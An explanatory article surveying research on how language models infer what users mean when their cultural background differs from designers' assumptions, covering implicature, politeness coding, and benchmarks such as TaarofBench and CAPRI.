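# How AI systems infer what a user means when their background and assumptions differ from the designer's

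## What users leave unsaid and why background matters

People who ask for help usually leave part of what they want unsaid and expect the listener to fill it in. A language model (an AI system trained on text to produce text, like those behind current chat assistants) does this with assumptions that come from its training data and its designers' choices. A user whose culture, class, language or habits differ from those assumptions can get an answer that matches the wording of the request but not what they meant. For example, an employee might type, "Write a note turning down my boss's dinner invitation."

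That request has at least two readings, or possible meanings. The employee may want a plain, two-line refusal of the dinner, such as "Thank you, but I can't come on Friday." Or they may want a softer one that thanks the boss at more length, apologises, gives a reason and perhaps proposes another evening. The plain note might offend some bosses, and the softer one might seem like grovelling to others.

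The user's intent is the result the user wants, whether or not the words state it. For the employee it is probably a free evening and a boss who has not taken offence, but the request mentions only the evening. A system that knows nothing about the employee must still adopt some reading of the request, and this is its default reading. *LUCid* (2026), a paper on long-term personalisation, objects that people outside the assumed group get an ill-fitting answer with no sign that the system assumed anything. Defaults are also not neutral. For the three language models that Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) examined in *The Culture Within*, leaving out the country had much the same effect as naming the United States.

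Users often leave something out of their requests. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to sort 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test AI systems. About 18% lacked information that any answer would need ("What is the best team in the league?"), 19% depended on opinion or personal values, and 76% allowed many different detailed answers; a query could fall into more than one category. Fewer than 2% were ambiguous because a word had more than one meaning, as in "What is a transformer?" The dinner request isn't ambiguous in that way either, since every word in it is clear.

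### Implicature and common ground

Listeners routinely understand what speakers leave unsaid, and philosophers of language have a fairly detailed account of how. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, introduced the term implicature for what a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out from context and convention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies, "I have to work." Alan understands that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. If he had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have conveyed something else.

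Grice's explanation is that hearers presume a speaker is cooperating by contributing what the conversation needs at that point. Barb's reply doesn't literally answer Alan's question, but he has no reason to think she has stopped cooperating. Her reply would be relevant if she thought that work ruled out the party, and she can expect him to see this. Alan can therefore conclude that she means she isn't going. People rarely go through these steps consciously, but Grice held that a hearer must be able to work out a conversational implicature in this way.

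Grice also listed what the hearer draws on: the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, and other background knowledge. He added that both parties must have all of this available and must know or assume that they do. A hearer who grew up elsewhere may know the words but lack the background, or may have it when the speaker has no good reason to assume so.

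(Strictly, Grice's term applies to statements, and the dinner request is an instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats what people convey through questions and imperatives as similar in many important ways, so the stretch is a small one.)

Common ground is what both parties to a conversation take for granted and know that they share. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred to say she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but it isn't common ground between them because neither knows that the other has it. If she had addressed one email to both of them, it would be common ground, and Fred could ask Barney where the three of them should eat without first explaining that Betty will be there.

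Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) starts with a simple model in which a proposition is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. In this model, a speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common belief. They can be wrong about that, so two people can each rely on presuppositions that the other doesn't hold. Stalnaker then loosens the model because people also accept assumptions for the sake of a conversation, but their presuppositions can still differ.

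Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, argued that people rely on a shared basis for what they take for granted, and doubted that anyone holds an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. A shared basis is a fact or situation that both people are aware of, that shows each of them the other is aware of it too, and that indicates what they take for granted. In Clark's example, a father and son look at a conch shell on a beach, and the scene itself is the basis. Clark distinguished personal common ground, which comes from experiences people have had together, from communal common ground, which comes from the communities they belong to. Once two strangers at a party discover that both love classical music, each can mention a minor key or a bassoon without explanation.

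This account fits a chat assistant fairly well. When a user and an assistant first talk, they have no personal common ground, so anything the assistant understands beyond the words has to come from what the user's communities share. A language model may have learned a lot about how people in Osaka or Lagos decline invitations, but that alone gives it no common ground with a user from Osaka, because nothing in the conversation has yet established where the user is from.

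Errors about common ground can also stay hidden. In Clark's example, the father believes the two of them have agreed that the shell is a snail shell. He learns he is wrong only when a later remark about it draws the reply "What snail shell?" An AI system may never get such a reply if an employee copies a note out of the chat window and sends it.

### Background is wider than nationality

Clark lists many kinds of community that people use to guess what others know, based on nationality, place of residence, education, occupation, employer, hobby, language, religion, politics, ethnicity, subculture, age cohort and gender. Many of these communities are nested. Speakers of Auckland English are a subset of New Zealand English speakers, who are a subset of all English speakers. Clark adds that the expected course of some everyday joint activities varies by local region and social class. For example,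 middle-class Californians assume that other middle-class Californians share certain norms about when to arrive at a party.

Malaviya and colleagues arrived at a similar list in their work on AI. They note that queries commonly leave out details such as the user's expertise, location, age group, fluency in the language, cultural background, profession, political views and gender.

Knowing the employee's nationality would settle little of what the dinner request leaves unsaid. For many people in the north of England, and many working-class speakers elsewhere in Britain, dinner is the midday meal. If the boss meant midday, a note saying the employee is busy "that evening" would be puzzling. A Muslim employee who is fasting may be happy to give that as the reason for declining, or may prefer to keep it private. A twenty-two-year-old in a first job may want a softer refusal than a colleague two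 years from retirement would. The boss's background matters too, and the employee has probably already allowed for it without saying so in the request.

### Three gaps that background creates

Differences in background do their damage in different ways, and a remedy for one need not help with another.

Some of these differences are in local conventions. The date 03/04/02 means 4 March 2002 to most Americans, 3 April 2002 across most of Europe, and 2 April 2003 in Japan, according to *Date formats*, a guide from W3C, the World Wide Web's standards body. Conventions for currency, temperature and distance also vary by place. Once the system has the user's location, there is a right answer. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, chose measurement units as a relatively safe thing to adapt to a user's culture because countries standardise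 them. Often the ambiguity can also be avoided. When a date might be misread, W3C advises spelling out the month and using a four-digit year, so there is no need to guess the reader's background.

Ways of speaking are harder to interpret. People from different backgrounds can want the same result but express it in quite different words. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of an employee asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock. An American might say "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal the same doubt with "It is possible". A system can misread a user's indirectness, and it can also write something on the user's behalf that is too blunt or too elaborate for the recipient. The dinner note carries the second risk, and refusing a superior is awkward in any workplace.

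Users also differ in their preferences and values, meaning what they want once everyone has understood everything. Two employees from the same town, working in the same office, may both recognise the softened note as customary, but one wants it while the other finds the custom servile and wants two honest lines. Skill with polite formulas won't tell a system which employee it is writing for. Tenzer and colleagues make the same distinction using the reverse case, in which a language model might endorse deference to superiors on an abstract questionnaire and still phrase a workplace email bluntly. Testing whether a system agrees with a group's values therefore gives only weak evidence of whether it can follow the group's manners, and vice versa.

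### A formula for weighing readings

A short piece of probability ties these ideas together. Write *u* for the user's words, *m* for a possible reading and *b* for a possible background. Then

P(m | u) = Σ_b P(m | u, b) × P(b | u)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the user has reading *m* in mind, given only the words. For each background, the right side multiplies two probabilities: that someone of that background would mean *m* by those words, and that this user has that background. The Σ adds up the results. This is the law of total probability, which holds as long as the backgrounds don't overlap and together cover everyone. Miao and colleagues write their ideal culturally aware answer in the same form, with the whole conversation in place of *u* and the system's answer in place of *m*.

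Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose there are only two groups. From the way the employee writes, the system puts the probability of group A at 80% and of group B at 20%. In group A, 70% of people who make this request want the softened note; in group B, 20% do. Then

P(softened) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.60

and the plain note gets the remaining 0.40. The softened note is the better bet, though not by much.

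If the probability that the employee belonged to group A rose to 1, the probability of the softened reading would rise only to 0.70, and three in ten employees would still get the wrong note. If the probability of group A fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the two readings would be equally likely, at 0.50 each. A system that treats every user as a member of group A effectively sets P(A | u) to 1 regardless of the evidence, so it gives the softened reading a probability of 0.70 even for members of group B, four-fifths of whom want the plain note.

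The 0.60 is the probability that the softened note is the right one of the two, so it doesn't support writing a compromise note that is 60% soft, which might please nobody. It also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do. If an abrupt refusal would do more harm than an over-polite one, the softened note could be the sensible choice even if its probability were well under 50%.

The two main approaches to the problem work on different parts of the formula. A culture-indexed preference model is a fixed model that uses a group label to look up or predict what a user wants. It supplies P(m | u, b), the 70% and the 20% in the example, from data about groups. Simple lookups of this kind have existed for years for local conventions. Unicode, which sets the standard for representing the world's writing systems on computers, maintains a repository of the usual formats for dates, numbers,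 currencies and units in over 100 languages and their regional variants, and every modern operating system and browser incorporates it. Nobody maintains a comparable table of what people mean when they refuse dinner. A culture-indexed model also needs P(b | u). Either the user states a background, or the system guesses it from cues, which are details in the conversation such as a shop name, a dialect word or the language itself.

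The system can instead collect new evidence from the user by asking a clarifying question, which is meant to reveal which reading the user has in mind. The question's effect on the formula depends on what it asks about. The answer to "Which country do you work in?" changes the weights on the backgrounds but not the 70% or the 20%. "Would you like this short and direct, or warmer, with a reason?" asks about the reading directly, and after a clear answer the system hardly needs the background. Clarifying questions take the user's time and patience, so not every doubt is worth asking about.

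A system can use group data to make a first estimate of what a user means and to identify which interpretations are plausible enough to ask about. The user's answer can then override the estimate.

### Surveys, value scales and countries

Much of the group data comes from a handful of sources that long predate chat assistants. The World Values Survey has collected answers from national samples about religion, family, work, politics and trust in repeated waves since 1981, and researchers use it widely to build and test culture-indexed models. The European Social Survey has done similar work across Europe roughly every two years since 2002. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries filled in around 1970 to score whole countries on dimensions such as individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept that power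 is unequal. In 1992 the psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values that individuals hold, among them tradition, security and benevolence; a later version divides them into nineteen. Arif and colleagues, for instance, label social norms with Schwartz's refined values and use the World Values Survey to measure how far apart countries are.

None of these instruments was designed to measure how a person would decline a boss's dinner invitation. Anyone using them to estimate P(softened | u, b) has to infer it from something like a country's power distance score, which is much less reliable than looking up a date format.

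The label *b* in such models is most often a country, which serves as a cultural proxy, meaning a measurable label that stands in for a culture. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviewed 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality in this way. Country is a practical choice because surveys report results by country and finer labels multiply quickly. Ten countries, five age bands and four levels of education already make 200 backgrounds, each needing its own estimate for every kind of request. Many of the reviewed papers concede that nations are political units whose populations are not culturally uniform.

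## Understanding indirect requests and polite formulas

Knowing a user's country is little help to a system that misunderstands whether the user is requesting, refusing, offering, thanking or complaining. Grammar is not a reliable guide to this. "Can you open the window?" is grammatically a question and "It's cold in here" is a statement, but both can be requests. Linguists call these indirect speech acts.

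A hearer can use Grice's reasoning to interpret "It's cold in here" as a request to close an open window. The hearer already knows it's cold, so the speaker must have some other purpose, and getting the window closed is the obvious candidate. Hardly anyone reasons like this about "Can you open the window?" because English speakers have used the form for requests so often that they simply hear a request. Convention makes this quick, but only for people who share the convention. In Ireland and Scotland, "Will I make the tea?" is an offer, but a listener from elsewhere may take it as a question about the future.

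### Coding how direct a request is

In the 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka and other linguists set up the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP) to compare how speakers of different languages make requests and apologies. Their coding scheme sorts requests by how directly they state what the speaker wants. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the scheme with one request at four levels.

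| Level | Wording | What the hearer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Open the window." | Nothing |
| Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" | That this question is customarily a request |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | One step, from fresh air to the window |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | Two or more steps, from a complaint to a wish to the window |

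The original scheme is finer, with nine grades. For example, it codes "I must ask you to open the window" separately from "I'd like you to open the window".

Besides choosing how direct to be, speakers can mitigate a request by using words that reduce its force. "Open the window, would you? I've got a headache" is a command, but the tag and the reason soften it a good deal. Forms of address also affect how a request comes across. An English speaker chooses between "Judith" and "Professor Smith", and a Japanese speaker nearly always adds a respectful suffix such as *-san* or *-sama* to the name.

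Indirectness is a tolerable measure of politeness in English, but Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found it is not in Japanese and Korean, where deference depends more on rank, status and age. A direct demand can still be polite in those languages if the speaker uses the right honorific form. A system that equated indirectness with politeness would misclassify a direct but respectful Korean request as rude.

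Kim and colleagues also built a test, READI, that uses the three indirect levels. Each of its 102 items (57 in Korean and 45 in English) pairs a picture of a scene with an indirect remark, and the model picks the speaker's purpose from four options. Google's Gemini 3 got 93% of the English items and 88% of the Korean ones right, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 82% and 78%. Small open models scored from 25% to 76%. Averaged over the models, accuracy in English was 80% for conventional requests, 85% for strong hints and 45% for mild hints. In Korean it was 77%, 58% and 50%, so accuracy already dropped at strong hints. The models often mistook a hint for a plain description of the scene.

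The Korean and English items show different scenes, so some of the gap between the languages may come from one set being harder. The pictures also matter less than the design suggests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled them so that each remark came with an unrelated scene, Gemini 3 still answered 80% of the English items and 81% of the Korean ones correctly. They reasonably cite the drop in accuracy as evidence that models use the pictures, but the remark and the answer options evidently provide strong clues too.

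### Hints to an assistant

People also hint to chat assistants. Suppose the employee from the earlier example had typed, "My boss has asked me to dinner and I really can't face it." They might want a note to send, advice on whether to go, or sympathy.

Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, sorted messages like this by whether the sender wants information, direction (guidance on what to do), or a response to a feeling. They wrote 30 English prompts, ten of each kind, and used them in three experiments.

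In the first, 51 people labelled the prompts after reading short definitions of the three kinds. On average, two people agreed only 61% of the time, and on the most contested prompt the most popular label got 43% of the votes. GPT-4o matched the most popular label on 26 of the 30 prompts and GPT-4 on 22. GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, the number expected from random guessing among three labels.

In the second experiment, five models answered each prompt with and without a sentence or two telling them which kind of message it was. Another 84 people rated the replies for relevance and quality on five-point scales. Including this information raised both ratings. The gain was between a quarter and two-fifths of a point for messages that sought direction or expressed a feeling. It was smaller for messages that sought information and could have been due to chance, although Hota and Jokinen found no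 reliable difference between the kinds of message.

In the last experiment, 29 people compared ten pairs of replies and chose the one from the informed model 68% of the time. That figure probably overstates the method's advantage, because Hota and Jokinen drew the pairs from cases where ratings had differed by more than two points.

The researchers supplied the label in both rating experiments, so the gains show how much a correct guess would help, but the experiments did not test whether a system could make one. The raters were also imagining that they had sent the messages, so they could judge whether a reply suited the words but not whether it matched what a real sender meant.

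Systems with a narrower job face the same problem. A booking chatbot has to recognise that "I'm off work on Thursdays" is about an appointment, and its designers have to anticipate that phrasing. Brandt and Hazel (2024), in *Towards interculturally adaptive conversational AI*, point out that designers who script dialogue from imagination build in their own group's habits. Working from recordings of real calls helps, but favours the community that made the calls. Brandt and Hazel also cite research on the limits of speech recognition for African American Vernacular English and Indian English, where the system may fail to recognise the words before it can interpret the request. In another study they cite, native English speakers blamed the device when things went wrong, while second-language speakers blamed their own English.

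In *Improving chatbot design and intent recognition*, Dippold, Mold and Ghosh (2025) used the CCSARP scheme to classify requests in naturally occurring and simulated data. They wanted to help the language model behind their chatbot, Asa, recognise what patients want. Asa invites patients of Britain's National Health Service to book cervical screening appointments. One sample patient writes, "Please can you find me an appointment on February 28th?", and adds that first thing in the morning would be ideal. The question is a conventionally indirect request. The addition isn't phrased as a request, but a receptionist would still act on it.

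This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Dippold and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of method, and their published summary gives no figure for how many more requests Asa recognised afterwards. For the wider project, *Cervical Screening chatbot* (Dippold, Ghosh and Mold, 2025) reports a survey of 300 patients and seven interviews, and according to the University of Surrey's *Can adaptive language save lives?*, the analysis also covered 100 conversations. One concern was whether the invitation put too much pressure on patients. Asa's messages are speech acts too, and a cheerful "let's get you booked in" can sound like an offer of help to one patient and an order to another.

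### Pragmatic failure and "high-context" cultures

In 1983, the linguist Jenny Thomas gave the name "pragmatic failure" to the inability to understand what someone means by what they say. She distinguished pragmalinguistic failure, in which the hearer attaches the wrong force to an expression, from sociopragmatic failure, in which the speaker and hearer disagree about what the social situation requires.

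*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025), a study of Persian politeness, reports both kinds among participants with no Iranian background. One participant played a guest whose host presses chocolate on them, saying "I won't take no for an answer". The participant mistook this hospitality for aggression and replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" Others avoided the Persian courtesy because it would have felt rude or insincere to them. Thomas thought teachers could correct the pragmalinguistic kind fairly easily, but that the sociopragmatic kind needs more care because it touches people's values.

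The best-known account of why conventions differ is in the anthropologist Edward T. Hall's *Beyond Culture* (1976). Hall distinguished high-context communication, where much of the message lies in the setting and in what people already know about each other, from low-context communication, where the words have to convey it. The distinction is useful for describing ways of communicating, but it becomes a problem when people use it to rank nations, with Japan and Korea at the high-context end and the United States and Germany at the other.

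The evidence for such a ranking is poor. In 2008 Peter Cardon reviewed 224 articles from business and technical communication journals and found that they cited Hall's model more than any other theory of intercultural communication. Few researchers had tested its claims, and those tests often failed to support them, especially on directness. Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks and colleagues found in 2003 that Americans and East Asians differed more in indirectness at work than outside it. If an AI system learns that "Japanese people are indirect", the accuracy of that generalization therefore depends on who is talking to whom, and where.

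### American emails in Japanese

Researchers still use the national version, partly because it is easy to put in a prompt. Tenzer and colleagues used it to test whether cultural instructions change how a model translates. Employees of a large American technology company wrote five fictional emails to a supervisor that could be awkward to send: requesting a deadline extension, declining an after-hours event, disagreeing with a timeline, apologising for sending wrong data and saying thank you. GPT-4.5 then translated each email into Japanese under three prompts. One contained only a request for a translation. A fuller one named a Japanese supervisor as the recipient and included a request for a suitably respectful tone. The longest also included an explanation of Japanese business etiquette and a description of Japan as high-context.

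A trained coder who was a native Japanese speaker analysed the results, and forms of address changed most clearly. Under the plain prompt the supervisor kept their first name, with *-san* or *-sama* attached. Naming the recipient was enough to make GPT-4.5 switch to surnames, and the etiquette instructions added job titles. Words that intensified an apology or thanks rose from six in the English originals to twelve under each of the fuller prompts. The level of directness, supposedly the heart of the contrast between the two cultures, hardly moved. (There were only four to six coded statements in each set of emails, so a modest shift would have been hard to see.)

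Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated the translations. On a seven-point scale of appropriateness, translations from the plain prompt averaged 5.52, those from the prompt naming the recipient 5.72, and those from the prompt with etiquette instructions 5.83. The difference between the last two could have been due to chance. Willingness to do as the email asked rose from 5.41 with the plain prompt to 5.64 with the longest. A little context about the reader accounted for most of the improvement in tone, and the plain translations were already acceptable to most readers.

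In the extension request, the American writer had explained that a dashboard was out of date and that the colleague who owned it had promised to update it. Under the longest prompt, GPT-4.5 added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as self-deprecation, a customary Japanese way to soften a request, and it may well please a supervisor. It is also an admission of fault that the employee never made. The researchers asked Japanese readers how the emails came across, but didn't ask the writers whether the translations still meant what they had intended. A writer who reads no Japanese would have no way of noticing the change.

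### Taarof

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people may not mean their offers or refusals. They repeat offers after a refusal, decline gifts while the giver insists, and deflect compliments. In an example from Gohari Sadr and colleagues, an Iranian taxi driver says at the end of a ride, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian would recognise the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying, but a foreigner might thank the driver and leave without paying.

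Gohari Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench to test whether language models can do this. They collected 30 forms of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references and wrote scenarios around them. GPT-4 then produced two variations of each scenario, and five native speakers with relevant expertise reviewed all 450 scenarios. Each one gives a place in Iran, roles for the model and the user, some context and an opening line, to which the model has to reply.

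Seventy per cent of the scenarios call for taarof. In one, the model plays an employee whose boss gets up to pour a coffee and asks if the employee wants some. The employee should decline at first. In the remaining 30 per cent, taarof would be out of place. In one of these, the model plays a CEO whose employee has brought in a special tea from their own culture and offers some. The CEO should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful. Both scenes involve the offer of a drink in an Iranian office but call for different replies, which is another reason to doubt that a single national setting for "indirectness" could work.

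The researchers also used GPT-4 to judge the replies. They gave it the scenario, the reply and a written statement of what Persian norms require, and it produced a yes-or-no judgment of whether the reply met that expectation. The researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4's on 94% of them. They tested five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios.

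| Who answered | Correct where taarof was called for | Correct where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| People with no Iranian background | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models' scores look much like those of people with no Iranian background. They also look like those of a system that takes nearly every offer at face value, which is the right response in most of the scenes without taarof. The high scores in the right-hand column are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell scenes with taarof from scenes without it.

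The models had some knowledge of taarof. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on the scenes that called for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33 percentage points, Claude 25, Llama 13 and Dorna 11, presumably because the language is a cue. The English versions had already said that the scene was in Iran, but this seems to have had little effect on the three larger models, since deleting those words made almost no difference to their scores. An Iranian in London who writes to an assistant in English is therefore at a disadvantage.

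Training helped too. Without it, Llama 3 scored 37% on the taarof scenes in a test set of 105 scenarios, or 58% with twelve worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on good replies alone brought the score to 59%, and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, brought it to 79%, close to native speakers. Scores on the other scenes also rose, from 63% to 78% with the first method and 70% with the second, so the model hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. The gains may be somewhat inflated because GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also graded the test.

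A general politeness check would have missed most of the original failures. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations where taarof was expected. When a co-worker offers some of their lunch, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some" is polite by American standards, but in Iran the person should refuse first.

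Some replies passed for doubtful reasons. GPT-4o turned down a woman's offer to pay for dinner, saying that custom requires the man to pay. The norm in that scene is to insist on paying regardless of who offers, and nobody had told the model that it was playing a man. All five models scored higher when the user's character was a woman, and the difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude.

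All five models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a rerun on later ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Gemini 3's scores on READI suggest that indirect speech has become easier for them, so the 34–42% is best read as a result for 2024 models. The test's design is a more lasting problem than the age of the models.

### Acting like a native speaker

TaarofBench has the model play an Iranian and checks whether it behaves as an Iranian should. A chat assistant usually has a different task. Suppose a user returns a borrowed drill to an Iranian neighbour, who says "Keep it, it's yours", and the user asks the assistant what to do. The assistant has to judge whether the neighbour means it, then help with what the user wants, which might be to keep the drill, stay on good terms or learn the custom. Producing a polite refusal in a role-play takes some of the same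 knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can find out what either person intends.

The two goals conflict in some scenarios. In one, the model plays an employee with a seafood allergy whose boss proposes a team dinner of sushi. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 accepted and said it would choose a restaurant without seafood. This counted as a failure, because an employee should at first keep dietary needs to themselves. That may accurately describe Iranian manners, but a user with an allergy who wants help answering such an invitation presumably wants a polite way to avoid getting ill.

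Native speakers don't all behave alike either. In the scenes that called for taarof, nearly one in five of their replies didn't match the written expectation. Some of those may be slips or the judge's errors, but others probably came from people who would rather accept the coffee. Even a system that is certain someone is Iranian therefore can't be sure whether they mean an offer, and TaarofBench doesn't measure how often Iranians' offers are sincere.

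Iranians deal with doubt about whether an offer or refusal is sincere by continuing the conversation. A host offers food again after a refusal, and a guest who is really full has to say so firmly. Speakers can also set aside the ritual politeness, called taarof, at the start to invite a genuine answer. TaarofBench ends after a single reply, so it doesn't show the model whether the taxi driver takes the money after the passenger insists on paying.

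## Guessing a user's background from cues and acting on the guess

To improve an answer using a user's background, a system has to infer the background from the conversation and then adjust the answer to fit. It can do the first step well and still skip the second. In the formula for weighing readings, the first step supplies P(b | u), the probabilities of the possible backgrounds, and the system then uses these to choose between readings.

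A system can also guess a user's background correctly, act on the guess, and still give a poor answer. Suppose a French woman who has just moved to Chicago asks, in English, what temperature to bake a gratin at. Earlier she mentioned buying a kitchen thermometer on Fnac.com, a French shopping site, so the system infers that she is French and answers in Celsius. The inference is right, but the dial on her American oven is in Fahrenheit. The right unit depends on where the oven is, and the name of a shop is poor evidence of that.

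### Cues and how they mislead

| Cue | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated origin | "I'm from Brazil" | The user may have left Brazil twenty years ago |
| Name | Wei Zhang | The user's family may have emigrated generations ago |
| Shop or service | Fnac, Flipkart | Migrants keep using shops they know, and some shops serve several countries |
| Spelling and formats | "colour", 15/09/1952 | Many countries share them, and software often chooses them |
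| Dialect | "I done had a cough" | Speakers switch dialects, and not everyone in a group speaks its dialect |
| Language of the request | Spanish | Spanish speakers live in many countries, and bilingual people often write to assistants in English |
| Stored profile | "User lives in Lyon" | The entry may be out of date, or may come from a request made for a friend |

Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that assistants get users' names by asking for them, from documents such as CVs, and from memory features that store them. Mixed names are a particular problem. In *Name of Thrones*, a study of how models rank students by name, models gave East and Southeast Asian students, particularly girls, higher status if they had a Western first name, so two sisters could be treated differently if only one used a Western name.

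Stored profiles also go out of date. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes existing memory systems as biased towards keeping old entries, so the engineer's profile may still list Lyon long after she has settled in Chicago.

Models also infer far more from some cues than from others. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models to classify American users as Black, White or unknown. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified the user as Black 99% of the time. It did so for about 10% of prompts in African American Vernacular English, between 9% and 36% of prompts with a typically Black first name (depending on the list of names), and under 2% of prompts that followed a Black user's earlier conversations. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" by default,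 so the low rates may partly reflect a tendency to avoid guessing race.

### Testing both steps with units of measurement

Miao and colleagues built a dataset called CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference) to test the two steps separately. It contains 4,992 conversations in which a user and a chatbot discuss a picture, and each ends with a question such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The answer needs a unit of temperature, distance, speed, area or money in 3,672 conversations. The researchers graded only the unit, so a model that misread the thermometer could still be graded correct.

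The users come from ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. Each conversation has six versions, with different amounts of evidence about the user's country:

- the final question alone;
- a full conversation with no cues;
- a conversation that stops after one cue;
- a conversation that stops after a second cue;
- the full conversation with both cues;
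- the cue-free conversation with "I am from" and the country's name added.

The cues are details such as names, shops, postcodes and phone-number formats. People who had lived in the relevant country for at least five years answered in the chatbot's place and chose a suitable unit 91% of the time, so the cues were clear enough. When the researchers mixed in conversations with American users, the figure fell to 75%, perhaps because some participants kept answering for the country they had signed up for.

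Without cues, the models almost never named the right country, but they got 30–60% of the units right because a plausible guess is often correct. One cue raised their accuracy on the country to around 80%, and a second made it almost perfect. Their accuracy on units rose much more slowly and was still lower when both cues were present. The prompt had asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background, so a missing instruction doesn't explain the gap. When users stated their country outright, the gap narrowed for every model except Meta's Llama 3.2.

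A system can score fairly well on units without adapting much to the user. Eight of the ten countries use metric units throughout, so a system that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and US dollars would get about 74% of these conversations right. Price questions are the most demanding because each of the ten countries uses a different currency.

### Inferring first, then answering

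Miao and colleagues then let the models reason before answering. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning improved the units, and an instruction to work out the user's background first improved them more. With that instruction, the best reasoning model in each family got the unit right at least as often as it had named the country. (Units can come out ahead because a system that mistakes a Brazilian for a Colombian will still answer in Celsius.)

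The researchers attribute this to models storing the relevant facts in isolation. A model can recognise Fnac as French and recall that France uses Celsius, but nothing in the question about the thermometer prompts it to combine the two. Once it has written "the user is from France" in its reasoning, every later word depends partly on that sentence, so the task becomes much like the easier one in which the user has stated a country.

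Larger models benefited more. Miao and colleagues counted how often the reasoning explicitly linked the inferred background to the answer, as in "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". Google's Gemma 4 made this link 3% of the time in its smallest version, 37% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. Alibaba's Qwen3 made it 71% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 97% with 32 billion. The count is rough because it relies on matching phrases, but accuracy followed the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast Google model for everyday chat, nearly closed the gap after a single cue.

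A model that writes down one country then treats its guess as certain. This does little harm when two clear cues agree, but more when the only cue is an ambiguous name. CAPRI wouldn't reveal this drawback of the method.

### What models assume without cues

When asked to name the user's country from the final question alone, the models most often answered "unknown". When they did name a country, it was most often the US, and the larger Qwen model chose the US 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly answered in metric rather than US units. Their prices followed American usage, though, and Gemini gave every price in dollars.

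A model's answers don't all follow one country's defaults, even though Arif and colleagues found that leaving out the country had much the same effect as naming the United States. The frequency of terms in web text explains part of the pattern. Miao and colleagues found 113 million occurrences of "USD" in a large collection of web text, compared with 58 million for all the other currencies they checked combined. But the same collection favoured imperial units for speed, so frequency doesn't explain the general preference for metric.

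The remaining 1,320 conversations involve words with no official standard. For example, a model has to choose whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening", or whether a basket holds "some" or "half" of the eggs. These questions have no correct answers, so the researchers counted how often cues changed a model's choice. Both cues together changed between 5.6% and 8.5% of answers compared with the cue-free conversation, depending on the model. Answers also differed more between countries when conversations contained more cues.

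Not all of this is cultural adaptation. In one set of clock pictures, the first cue moved Gemini from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. The researchers also ranked countries by how far their cues shifted each model, and China was closest to the default of Qwen, a Chinese model. That is suggestive, but the margin of error for each country was about 4 percentage points, wide enough to cover most of the differences in the ranking.

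Units are an easy case because countries standardise them, but even so the UK mixes systems, with miles on road signs and metres for shorter lengths, so Miao and colleagues left British users out of the distance and area questions. In the dinner note example from the first section, knowing the employee's group for certain still left three in ten people with the wrong note. CAPRI shows that models can fail to use a background they have identified, but fixing that failure would not solve the problem for preferences that vary within a country.

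According to *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), speech models made limited use of the age or gender suggested by a speaker's voice when adapting answers. Their answers mostly followed the patterns of the text models they were built on.

### Answering in the user's language

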